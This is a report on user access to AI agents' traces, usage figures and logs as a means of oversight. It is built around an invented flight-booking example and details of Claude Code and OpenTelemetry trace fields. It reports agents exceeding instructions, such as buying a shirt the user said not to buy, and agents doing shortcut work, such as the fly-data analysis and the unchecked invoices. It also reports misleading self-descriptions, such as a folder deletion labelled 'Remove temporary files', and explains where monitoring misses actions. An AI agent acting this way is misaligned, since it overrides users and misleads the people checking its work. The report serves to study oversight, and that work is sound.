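# User access to usage, failure and session records as oversight of AI agents

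## How user access to agent records is meant to work as oversight

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours, while the person who set the task does something else. Agents increasingly use tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. *How are AI Agents used?*, an analysis of 177,436 published agent tools by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that such tools grew from 27% to 65% of usage over the sixteen months to February 2026.

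Users who do not watch an agent as it runs need another way to check its work. Many products therefore let them open records of what the agent did, what resources it used and where it failed. These records are meant to make oversight possible. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise failures and deal with them.

### One purchase and its records

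Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy two plane tickets to Lisbon for Saturday the 12th, at under $400 each, and then goes into a meeting. Not every airline allows this. *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights* (Broderick, 2026) reports that United does not let AI assistants book for travellers. The model cannot open a website by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the browser on the model's instructions and passes the results back. The harness also asks the woman for permission where her settings require it, and usually records what happened. A session is everything from her first prompt to the end of the run. Its trace is the ordered record of her prompt, the calls to the model, the tool calls and their results.

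Passi and Singh, who call the harness the "action layer", point out that a check has to cover both the model and the harness. The harness may run every step without an error while the model directs it to the wrong steps. For example, an agent buying tickets could load every page and complete the payment but book the wrong date.

Four parties may want the trace, for different reasons. The user wants to know whether she got what she asked for and, if not, where it went wrong. If the trip is for work and her employer supplied the agent, the employer cares about spending and company data across all its staff. The provider, which runs the agent for customers, wants to find faults and catch abuse. Outside auditors, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer, want to check how the other three behaved.

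The provider normally starts with the best view of what an agent does, because the agent's inputs and outputs all pass through the provider's systems, but even that view is incomplete. The AI company Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company cannot reliably group separate requests into sessions when other businesses build their own agents on its models. If a travel start-up had built the ticket agent that way, Anthropic would see individual tool calls, and only the start-up could put the session together.

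The airline and the payment service also keep records, which are not necessarily linked to the agent's. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a man who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer can show an order from his account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. These records may all be accurate, yet none of them links the charge to the task he set. A US Senate bill of July 2026 that would require some agents to keep real-time records does not expressly require such a link.

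### What has to go right

The woman's records work as oversight only if the harness recorded the event that matters, she has permission to see the entry, she looks at it, she recognises that something is wrong, and she can still do something about it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the process is at best as reliable as its least reliable step, and usually much less reliable.

*AgentSpy* (2026) explains that an agent's own record can be incomplete because its smallest unit is a single action. If an agent booking a ticket writes and runs a script to compare fares, the record has an entry for running the script, but not necessarily for the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. A script that also read the user's saved passwords could leave the same entry. The paper presents a tool that watches agents from the level of the operating system and records every program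 start, file access and network contact, whether the agent acted directly or through a script.

Whether users may see an agent's records depends partly on what the product offers and partly on who bought it. An employer can hold a full trace of the Lisbon booking and show the employee only the receipt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that for many of the agents companies buy for their staff, the public documentation does not make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

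Access to records works as oversight only if users read them, and the evidence here is not encouraging. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning. When they did open a log, they skimmed it. They put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code, and several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. The sample is small, and twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the interviewers. The interviews also date from summer 2025, and the developers were assigning small, quick tasks, which the researchers suspect is why they saw little need to watch. Longer runs may give people more reason to open the log, though they also leave more to read. But these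 were experienced programmers who knew what a trace was, and a traveller who already has a confirmation email for a trip an agent booked has less reason to check the log.

To recognise a fault in a trace, a user needs knowledge that the trace does not contain. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used data on fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group. It produced a tidy file with numbers inside the permitted margin, and the team at first counted the task as a success. When they reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group and, according to the lead researcher, skipped the separate averages for each fly. That fly happened to move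 at about the average speed. Someone who read the trace without knowing the laboratory's norm of computing per fly and then averaging could easily have missed the shortcut.

The same researcher described a worse possibility. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

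Last, she must still be able to act on what she finds. If the fare is refundable, she can notice the wrong date that evening and still cancel. If it isn't, the trace may help her dispute the charge or word her next request better, but it won't get her a flight to Lisbon on the 12th. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless against consequential actions that can't be reversed.

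It is hard to say how common such actions are. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface were irreversible. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's own model did the classifying, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the figure counts calls rather than tasks. A session with 200 harmless page loads and one non-refundable payment would have a rate of about 0.5%. Users also cannot always stop an agent midway. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of the 30 products they studied at the end of 2025, while two browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

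Passi and Singh list four requirements for oversight, which overlap with this chain: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They complain that builders mostly supply intervention, through pause buttons and confirmation prompts, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

### How this differs from approving each action

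Many harnesses can pause before a risky step until the user approves it. During the meeting, the woman gets a prompt on her phone to approve a $389 payment to the airline. If she declines, no money moves, whereas a record she reads afterwards can't stop the payment. But the prompt covers only one step, so it may not reveal that the agent misread the date at the start or passed over a better flight six pages earlier. She could learn both from the trace, but only after she has paid.

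*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, describes the same trade-off in general terms: a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command, and an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Adding more prompts does not solve the problem, because people tire of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking yes but stop paying attention to what they approve.

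Anthropic's usage data show that people move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

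A user who interrupts an agent was not necessarily reading its record. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice slowness without reading the record. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Human involvement is also less common on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface, some form of it accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If approval covers less of the difficult work, oversight depends more on what people can find in the records.

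### The 2024 proposal

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024), published when agents still struggled with simple tasks. The paper argued that societies would need to know where, why, how and by whom agents were being used, and it assessed three kinds of measure for finding this out.

Agent identifiers let the other party to an interaction see that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In the ticket example, the agent's request to the airline would carry a label, which could come with an "agent card" listing, for example, the underlying model, its test results, the agent's permissions and the person it acts for. An airline could turn away agents without adequate guarantees.

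Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen, mostly by software. The provider might pause any payment above a set amount until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Because the decision has to be immediate, the method is better at enforcing clear rules, such as spending limits, than at catching subtle mistakes. It also works without storing anything, which matters to customers who do not want the provider to keep their data.

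Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can later work out what happened and who was responsible. Some harm only becomes recognisable long after the event, so Chan and colleagues thought that logs might have to outlast the agent. They also thought that more detailed logs would be more useful but more expensive and worse for privacy, and they did not recommend immediate adoption.

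In the paper, providers and the operators of outside tools hold the logs. It barely mentions users reading their own agents' histories. Chan's blog summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, does include them, describing logs as a way for "deployers or users" to review past behaviour, where a deployer is the company that runs the agent. The user access that products now offer thus extends a scheme designed mainly for companies, investigators and governments.

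Logs have since become common in products. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of 30 products had detailed action traces at the end of 2025, and another 6 showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they hit a limit. Identifiers are less common. For 21 of the 30 products, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was involved, and 6 presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

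### Two views of what the records are worth

One view is that people cannot oversee an agent without seeing what it does. Chan and colleagues compare agents to other cases of delegation, in which employers review their staff's performance, shareholders get audited accounts, and citizens can request government documents. None of these guarantees good conduct, but it would be hard to hold anyone to account without them. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to logs, arguing that records let developers, regulators and users reconstruct events, and that people cannot supervise agents effectively without enough transparency. Without a trace, the woman with the wrong tickets cannot tell whether she mistyped the date, the agent misread it or the airline's page changed it, so she does not know whom to complain to.

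The opposing view is that a record few people can use gives only an appearance of accountability. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the two-word answer would have had to read a raw log of 7,230 words. They add that the existence of a log can shift blame to the user, who may seem at fault for not checking it even when the builder's design made checking hopeless. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are held responsible for failures they had little power to prevent.

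Better displays might make 7,230 words of raw log easier to review. Mitchell and colleagues consider such tools necessary but insufficient, because explanations can be wrong and no display can prevent fatigue or give a reviewer skills she lacks. They add that relying on agents weakens those skills, though much of their evidence is early or comes from other kinds of automation. Samir Passi is an author of this paper, *The Oversight Fallacy* and the developer interviews, so the three are not independent sources.

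The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Chan grants that information alone does not reduce risk and that somebody needs a workable process for acting on it. Passi and Singh want organisations to insist on access to logs, and would like users to be able to click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. The camps differ over how much a company has achieved when it gives users a log and leaves the rest to them. The fruit fly case can support either side. The laboratory would have accepted a result that was right by luck if it had not had the trace, but the team still needed someone who knew how such an analysis should go and had the time to check.

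## What a session record contains and how trace formats are documented

The woman who asked for tickets to Lisbon can find a wrong date in her agent's trace only if the harness recorded the date. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference manual for the data that Claude Code exports, lists the fields that this harness records. The list also applies to agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. According to Anthropic, the SDK runs Claude Code underneath and so produces the same data. Suppose the travel start-up built the ticket agent with the SDK.

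### One prompt, entry by entry

Claude Code can export metrics, events and traces. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of tokens used. An event is a single time-stamped line that the harness writes when, for example, a tool finishes. A trace consists of spans, each of which covers one operation from start to end and can contain other spans. All three are off by default, and Anthropic still labels tracing a beta feature.

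Claude Code opens an interaction span for each prompt and closes it when the agent has finished responding. It nests a span inside this one for each request to the model and each tool call. A tool call's span contains one span for the time the agent waited for permission and another for the execution. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's requests and tool calls appear beneath the tool call that started it, so a reader can follow the work through several agents.

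The trace below is invented and shortened. The start-up has given its agent a tool called `book_flight`, which takes a city, a date and a price limit and buys the cheapest matching flight. The agent asks the woman for permission on her phone before it uses the tool. The start-up also records the text of prompts, which Claude Code leaves out by default.

| No. | Span | Inside | Length | Some of its fields |
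|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | – | 52 s | prompt: "Buy two tickets to Lisbon for Saturday the 12th, under $400 each" |
| 2 | Model request | 1 | 5 s | success: true; stop reason: tool use |
| 3 | Tool call | 1 | 43 s | tool: `book_flight`; `tool_use_id`: 7f |
| 4 | Wait for permission | 3 | 41 s | decision: accept; source: `user_temporary` |
| 5 | Execution | 3 | 2 s | success: true; `tool_use_id`: 7f |
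| 6 | Model request | 1 | 4 s | success: true; stop reason: end of turn |

The agent spent 41 of the 52 seconds waiting for the woman to tap "yes". The value `user_temporary` means she approved this one call and did not give standing permission. The booking then took two seconds and ended without an error. All six entries look fine, but none contains the date the agent sent to the airline.

### How identifiers join the entries

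The date is in the `tool_result` event, which Claude Code writes when a tool finishes. If the start-up has switched on tool details, this event includes the arguments that the model passed to the tool: Lisbon, $400 and 2026-12-13, which is a Sunday. The event has the same `tool_use_id` as entries 3 and 5, which identifies a single tool call. A reader can use this identifier to match the event to those entries and see that the booking date differs from the date in the prompt.

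A second event, `tool_decision`, has the same identifier and records the answer to the permission request. It is worth checking separately because the software that handles the request can change the tool's input before the tool runs. The two events then contain different arguments, and the agent's action differs slightly from the one the woman approved.

Claude Code gives each prompt an identifier, `prompt.id`, and copies it onto every event until the next prompt arrives. A reader can filter the events by this identifier to find everything that followed from one prompt. For the Lisbon booking, the filter would return the prompt, the two model requests, the permission decision and the tool result. A second identifier, `session.id`, covers the whole conversation, which may contain dozens of prompts.

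Anthropic advises sorting events by time stamp and using their sequence number, `event.sequence`, only to break ties. The count restarts each time the program starts, even if the user is resuming an earlier session. If the woman closes the app after lunch and resumes the session in the evening, an evening event can have a lower number than one from the morning. A home-made viewer that sorted by this number could place the payment before the search that led to it.

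Identifiers can also pass from one system to another. While tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier for the current trace to every shell command it runs. If a script is written to use the identifier, its own spans appear beneath the tool call that launched it. This partly closes the gap that *AgentSpy* describes, in which a log shows that a script ran but not what it did. However, a script that secretly reads saved passwords is unlikely to be written to record that. Claude Code also sends the identifier to some outside tools over the web. A payment service that stored it could in principle link a charge to the session behind it. That link was missing when Fortune's shopper got a shirt he had told his agent not to buy.

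### A shared vocabulary for traces

Many of these names are Anthropic's own. If every company invents its own names, a program written for one harness's traces cannot read another's. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation, is working on common names for generative AI, which it calls semantic conventions.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. A companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines the span for a call to a model. Running a tool has its own operation name, `execute_tool`. Under these conventions, the Lisbon trace would have an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with two `chat` spans and an `execute_tool` span beneath it. The 41-second wait has no obvious place, because the standard list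 in the April 2026 copies has eight operations, including text completion and document retrieval, but none for asking a person's permission. A harness may add its own operation, but other programs may not recognise it.

OpenTelemetry's conventions assign each field a requirement level. Only the operation name and provider name are required on every model-call span. Other fields are required under certain conditions, such as an error type if the call failed or a conversation identifier if one is available. The conventions recommend recording token counts, the name of the model that actually answered and the reason it stopped. The prompts, replies, system instructions and list of tools the model could use are opt-in, partly because they are likely to contain personal data.

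A harness can therefore follow the conventions fully and still leave out almost everything the woman would want to know. A conforming record of her booking could show only that an agent ran for 52 seconds on an Anthropic model, called a tool and met no error. An engineer could use that record to investigate why the service is slow, which is the kind of question this data has traditionally been used to answer, but it would not help the woman find the wrong Sunday.

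Even the two required fields need some care. Under OpenTelemetry, harness makers fill in the provider's name to the best of their knowledge, and it may differ from the company that ran the model. Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software that identifies the provider only by the format may record the wrong company. If the start-up manages the conversation history in its own code, it may also have to add the conversation identifier itself.

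### Whether the conventions are stable

Both specification pages carried the label "Development" in April 2026, meaning that the definitions could still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) explains that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, and that the new repository still had the Development label and no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move and does not mention stabilisation. In October, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a post in a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, still described the conventions as under development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reported in June that the working group had stabilised them that month, but this is almost certainly wrong.

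Shah's article also lists `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry had already replaced that name with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. Shah may have thought the standard had become stable when it had only moved to a new repository.

Greptime's list of changes gives a sense of how quickly the format is changing. Version 1.37 reworked how chat history is recorded, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added names for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens and required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name. As of May, Greptime knew of no public date for a stable version.

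OpenTelemetry tries to protect existing users from these changes. Software that already emits the names from version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so by default and offer the newer ones as an option. As a result, old and new names are both in use. Claude Code still used `gen_ai.system` in September 2026, so a company that searched its records for sessions by `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss the Claude Code sessions without getting an error message. Fngi describes the general case, in which a dashboard that filters on a field's old name silently loses part of its data after an update renames the field. The post recommends treating field names as a versioned contract and checking from time to time that the dashboard still covers all the sessions it should.

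Even a finished standard would take work to apply. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) explains that engineers have to find where to attach the recording code in each framework, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. This takes so much time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it. Engineers review the agents' plan and code, and a separate program checks the data the code emits.

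### OpenInference and the need for translation

OpenInference is another published format, used by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* lists eleven kinds of span, including LLM (a call to a language model), tool, agent and retriever. Some describe an application's internal workings. For example, a copy of the specification hosted by Mintlify defines a "chain" span as a starting point or a link between steps, such as the code that passes retrieved documents to a model.

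The two formats have the same basic structure. Each entry has an identifier for the trace, one for itself and one for its parent, along with a start time, an end time and a status, as in an example span from Arize. A program can therefore draw the same tree of steps from either format, but it needs a translation table to tell what the steps were.

| What the field holds | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | Claude Code |
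|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of step | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `openinference.span.kind` | `span.type` |
| Provider of the model | `gen_ai.provider.name` | `llm.system` | `gen_ai.system` |
| Messages sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | `llm.input_messages` | `body`, in a separate event |
| Identifier of a tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `message.tool_call_id` | `tool_use_id`, with a copy under OpenTelemetry's name |

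Companies that collect traces from many sources do this translation routinely. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, shows customers how to rename fields before the data reaches its system, using Claude Code as its example. But renaming can't supply a field that a harness never recorded. Dash0, which collects sessions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, notes that coverage varies among them and that a field a harness doesn't report is absent, not empty. If a manager compares the three agents on a field that one of them doesn't report, that agent's sessions don't appear in the chart, and a reader who doesn't know why could conclude that nobody uses it.

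A trace in a common format can still be hard to read. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts OpenTelemetry. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the output of an AI coding agent as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to make sense of, although all of it is in OpenTelemetry's format.

### Documented exports and internal transcripts

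Besides exporting events and spans to a collection server, which somebody has to set up, Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as a file in the user's home folder. Anthropic documents the exported events thoroughly, often noting the version in which a field's meaning changed, but it calls the transcript format internal. It warns that the format changes between versions, so a program that matches exported events to transcript entries can break with any release. A program that reads only the transcripts can break in the same way.

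This arrangement suits companies better than individuals. A firm with engineers can run a collection server and rely on the documented fields. A person who wants to check her own sessions already has the transcripts on her disk, in a format that Anthropic does not promise to keep. She can still read the files herself, but an update could break a small program she wrote to search a month of sessions for, say, every payment over $100. If the update renamed the field for the amount, the program might crash, which she would notice, or it might wrongly report that there were no such payments.

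Anthropic has an understandable reason to keep the transcript format internal. Its harness changes every few days, and development would be slower if each change had to stay compatible with a published format. The company could publish a smaller, stable set of fields for users, but it has not done so for transcripts.

Anthropic warns that the names and fields of spans may change while tracing is in beta. The monitoring manual nevertheless refers to a "stable span schema", but it excludes several fields that hold content, including tool inputs and the model's output. These excluded fields are the most useful for finding a wrong date, and they have the weakest guarantee of staying the same.

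Documentation matters because the names in a trace can mislead. Claude Code records the permission value `user_reject` when a user refuses a request. Before version 2.1.216, it also recorded this value when the permission request itself failed, for instance because the connection closed before anyone answered. An investigator with an older trace could therefore conclude that a user had refused an action she never saw. Anthropic's manual documents the change, which an investigator could not learn from the trace alone.

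Some databases can also lose the text of a prompt. They treat a dot in a field name as a sign of nesting, so they read `prompt.id` as an item called `id` inside a container called `prompt`. This conflicts with the field that holds the text, which is also named `prompt`. Anthropic added a second copy of the text under the name `prompt_text` in version 2.1.287. Older records in these databases may be missing prompts even though the harness exported them correctly.

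### What the harness measures and what the model writes

Some fields in a trace are measurements that the harness records, such as the time, the number of attempts, whether a tool returned an error and the answer to a permission request. The model does not set these values. The harness may also record information that the model lacks. For example, when a second agent switches models partway through a job, Claude Code records both the model the agent was meant to use and the one that gave the final response.

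Other fields contain text that the model wrote. When the agent runs a shell command, the exported details include the command and a `description`, in which the model explains what the command is for. If the agent deletes a folder called `receipts` and describes this as "Remove temporary files", the record includes both, and Anthropic documents no check that they match. The command is good evidence of what happened because the harness ran exactly that text. The description is only the model's account, and it doesn't affect what the command does.

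The Lisbon booking has the same split. The model wrote the 13th in the tool's arguments, and the airline's system booked the tickets for that date. The model's closing message might well read "Your tickets for Saturday the 12th are booked", since the prompt gave that date. The closing message is the part of the session the woman is most likely to read. If she takes it as a record of the booking, she will make a mistake similar to that of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who took an agent's plan as a record of what it had done.

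Measurements also have limits. Claude Code can record the first program in a shell command without the rest of the line, which protects privacy. It names only programs on a fixed list, such as `git` and `npm`, and marks all others as `other`. If a command moves into a folder and then deletes its contents, this measurement covers only the harmless first step. A `success` value of true means only that the tool ran without raising an error.

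When a conversation grows too large for the model to handle at once, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step it calls compaction. The event for this step records the approximate size of the conversation before and after, but not the summary itself. If the summary turned "Saturday the 12th" into "the weekend of the 12th", the agent would then be working from a looser instruction than the one the user gave, and the event would show only that 150,000 tokens had become 20,000. To see the new wording, a reader would need the raw requests to the model, which Claude Code exports only if someone turns on a separate setting.

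### Missing reasoning, authority and alternatives

Session records can be missing content even when every capture setting is on. Claude Code can store what a tool returned, but not if the tool call raised an error or the agent opened an image or a PDF. If an agent misread a date on a scanned itinerary, the record would show that it opened the file but would not include a copy of what it saw. By default, Claude Code also cuts off long results at about 60 kilobytes. If the collection server is unreachable, Claude Code drops the data without an error message and the agent keeps working.

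The session record omits the model's reasoning by design. Current models often work through a problem in text, called extended thinking, before they reply or call a tool. The fullest logging option in Claude Code exports each request and response, including the entire conversation history, but Anthropic redacts the extended thinking, and no setting restores it. OpenTelemetry's new count of reasoning tokens measures the amount of reasoning but doesn't record its content.

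For the Lisbon booking, this means the trace can show that the agent booked Sunday but perhaps not why. The agent may have misread the calendar, or it may have noticed that Sunday was cheaper and decided that she would prefer to save money. She would probably respond differently to a slip than to a decision she never authorised, but both produce the same date in the same field. The full reasoning would help, although the model writes that text too, so it would be a lead to follow up and not proof.

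Traces are also vague about who or what permitted an action. Claude Code labels every permission decision with a source. One source, `config`, means that the harness decided without prompting anyone. The event does not show whether the reason was a company policy, a rule in the user's own settings, the current permission mode, a grant from earlier in the session or the fact that the tool is harmless. An employer therefore cannot learn from this field whether staff or the IT department allowed agents to send email.

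In agents built with the SDK, `user_permanent` covers both a user's choice not to be asked again and every later call that the choice allows. If entry 4 had this value, the length of the wait would be the best clue to which of the two it recorded. Forty-one seconds suggests that a person read and answered a prompt, while a few milliseconds suggests that a rule she set earlier allowed the call.

The identity fields have a similar weakness, because Claude Code fills them in from the account it uses to reach Anthropic, which may not be the user's own. When a start-up serves thousands of travellers through one account, the record of every booking carries the start-up's identity unless its developers add the traveller's. When colleagues start a session by tagging Claude in a shared Slack channel, the agent works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic advises against using the user fields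 to identify who tagged it. A `user_prompt` event doesn't always mean that a user wrote something, because Claude Code also logs one for turns that it starts on its own.

No field links an action to the words that allowed it. The woman can use the `prompt.id` to trace the payment back to her request, but she has to judge for herself whether that request covered a Sunday flight. In a session with forty prompts, some of which loosen or withdraw earlier instructions, judging this takes a lot of reading.

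The hardest omission to notice in a session record is what the agent did not do. Anthropic's manual documents no field for options that the agent rejected or never considered. OpenTelemetry's opt-in list of available tools helps in part, because a reader can compare it with the tools the agent called and see, for instance, that the agent had a calendar but never opened it. OpenTelemetry discourages recording this list by default because of its size. If an agent reads fares page by page and the harness captures tool results, the trace includes the flights the agent saw but did not choose, though not its reasons. If the agent stopped after the first page, a cheaper Saturday flight on the second page would not appear in the trace, and the user would have to search for flights herself to find it.

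## Usage figures and read-only analytics

A usage record leaves out far more than a trace does. It consists of totals, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) an agent used, so it would not show that the woman asked for Saturday but her booking was for Sunday. But in Staufer and colleagues' survey, more products offered usage monitoring than detailed traces, so many people who want to check on an agent will have only the totals.

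### What the counters count

Claude Code keeps running counts of sessions, tokens, estimated cost, active time, lines of code, and accepted and rejected edits. Anthropic divides active time into user time, such as typing and reading, and time when the model and its tools are working. An hour of model and tool time with a minute of user time suggests a long unattended run, which an employer may care about more than its price.

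Session counts depend on how each product defines a session. Claude Code counts one each time a session starts or resumes, so a single conversation can count twice. It also counts one when a user opens the screen for managing agents, even though that isn't a conversation. Microsoft treats everything in one Outlook email thread as a single session, and in Teams, its chat program, it ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The same day's work could be one session by Microsoft's rules and six by Claude Code's.

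The count of accepted edits includes edits that the harness accepted without prompting anyone, so it is not a reliable measure of human review. An acceptance rate of 98% may mean that a developer read every edit and liked nearly all of them, or that her settings let them through. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use its coding agent Codex, explains that OpenAI leaves acceptance rates out of its compliance records because users tend to accept a change first, so the rates are almost always near 100%. Anthropic reports both the rate and the number of accepted lines. It does not subtract later deletions from that number, so 400 lines that a developer accepts and deletes an hour later stay in the total.

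### How the figures reach a dashboard

The figures can take two routes. In the first, the harness counts usage and sends the totals to a collection server. A database stores them, and a dashboard charts them. An administrator can fix the destination for the whole company, and Claude Code then removes any conflicting address a developer has set. A developer can still turn the export off unless the administrator has locked that setting too. Claude Code sends only the raw data, so whoever runs the receiving system has to set up any alerts.

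On the second route, the provider compiles the figures and publishes them in its own dashboard or through an API, which lets other programs fetch them. This takes less work, but the figures arrive later. According to Anthropic's *Analytics APIs*, activity figures usually become available early the following afternoon, UTC. Cost figures usually arrive within four hours, but Anthropic may revise them until about a week after the month ends. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* gives a typical delay of 6 to 12 hours and a target of up to 48. If an agent gets stuck at midnight, someone relying on these figures may not find out until later that morning or the next day.

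Some gaps in the provider's figures look like inactivity. Anthropic's analytics for Enterprise customers leave out Claude Code when a company runs it through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models. If a company manages its own encryption keys, the number of lines changed can be zero no matter how much code the agent wrote. A manager checking for agents that shouldn't be running could easily take that zero to mean there are none.

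### One request with two token counts

At each step, the harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again. To avoid reprocessing it all, the provider caches the parts it has already processed. Much of a long-running agent's input therefore comes from the cache, and the token count depends heavily on whether it includes cached tokens.

A request might have 1,200 fresh input tokens, 48,000 tokens read from the cache and 3,000 written to it. Claude Code's input field would show 1,200. OpenTelemetry's definition of input tokens includes both kinds of cache token, so its count would be 52,200, or 43.5 times as many. Both numbers are correct. Anthropic documents the difference and tells companies which three fields to add, but a dashboard that skips this step and compares Claude Code with a harness that follows OpenTelemetry will make Claude Code appear to use far fewer input tokens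 than it does.

Anthropic's figures may not match each other either. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a spending report with a column for prompt tokens. The column covers all the input to each request, including the conversation history, so it presumably follows the wider definition.

The choice of definition affects which faults an alert can catch. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 200 requests like this one. It has used 240,000 input tokens by the narrow count and 10.4 million by the wide count. An alert set at one million would not go off if it was based on Claude Code's input field.

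### Why the cost is an estimate

Converting tokens to dollars partly solves this problem, because each kind of token has its own price. At made-up prices of $3 per million fresh tokens, $0.30 per million cache reads and $3.75 per million cache writes, the input in the example costs about 2.9 cents. Pricing only the 1,200 fresh tokens would give 0.4 cents, and pricing all 52,200 at the fresh rate would give 15.7 cents.

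The cost that Claude Code exports is an approximation, and Anthropic refers customers to their provider's billing data for the actual amount. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code also overstated the cost when the usage data for one reply arrived in several pieces, adding roughly a full extra request for each extra piece. An investigator looking at an old cost spike should therefore check the version number before attributing it to the agent.

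An accurate spending report can still omit wasted usage. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans with a fixed price per seat, the report covers only usage beyond each seat's allowance. An agent could use up most of an employee's allowance on a pointless loop without increasing the reported spend.

### Faults that show up in the totals, and faults that don't

Loops are the easiest fault to find from usage figures. An agent that reloads the same broken page for three hours keeps using tokens but achieves nothing. Anthropic suggests alerts for cost spikes, unusual token consumption and large numbers of sessions from one user.

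Claude Code also labels tokens and cost by whether the main agent or a second agent made the request, so an administrator can see when an agent unexpectedly handed work to others. The event that marks the end of a second agent's run has a field called `total_tokens`, but it covers only the final request. The token counter has the total for the whole run.

Usage figures are suited to checking whether an agent ran, how much and on which model. Session counts can reveal runs that should not have happened, such as a forgotten scheduled job or work done with a stolen login. A model label shows whether an agent has switched to a model that nobody chose. A user who returns from a two-week holiday to find thousands of credits gone can tell that something is wrong without reading a trace.

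High cost alone is weaker evidence. GitHub tells subscribers to its coding assistant Copilot that a long agent session costs more because the agent is doing more work. In *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026), OpenAI promises to help administrators distinguish valuable work from patterns that "may require closer review". A breakdown by user, product and model narrows the search, but rewriting 300 files can cost about the same as rewriting one file 300 times, so the administrator still has to ask what the person was trying to do. Daily totals can also hide a small loop, because $6 of waste is hard to see in the figures of someone who normally spends $80.

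Usage figures don't help a user spot a wrong action that was cheap and short. The woman's agent made two requests to the model and one tool call. If it had booked the 12th instead of the 13th, only one digit would have changed, and the tokens, cost and duration would have been practically the same. A more careful agent would probably have cost more, because it would have opened the calendar before paying.

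Suspiciously low usage also deserves attention. An agent that has to check 300 invoices and finishes after using only enough tokens for ten has probably not checked them all. This agent would not trigger the spend-threshold alerts in Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, which are meant to catch overspending.

### What read-only access allows

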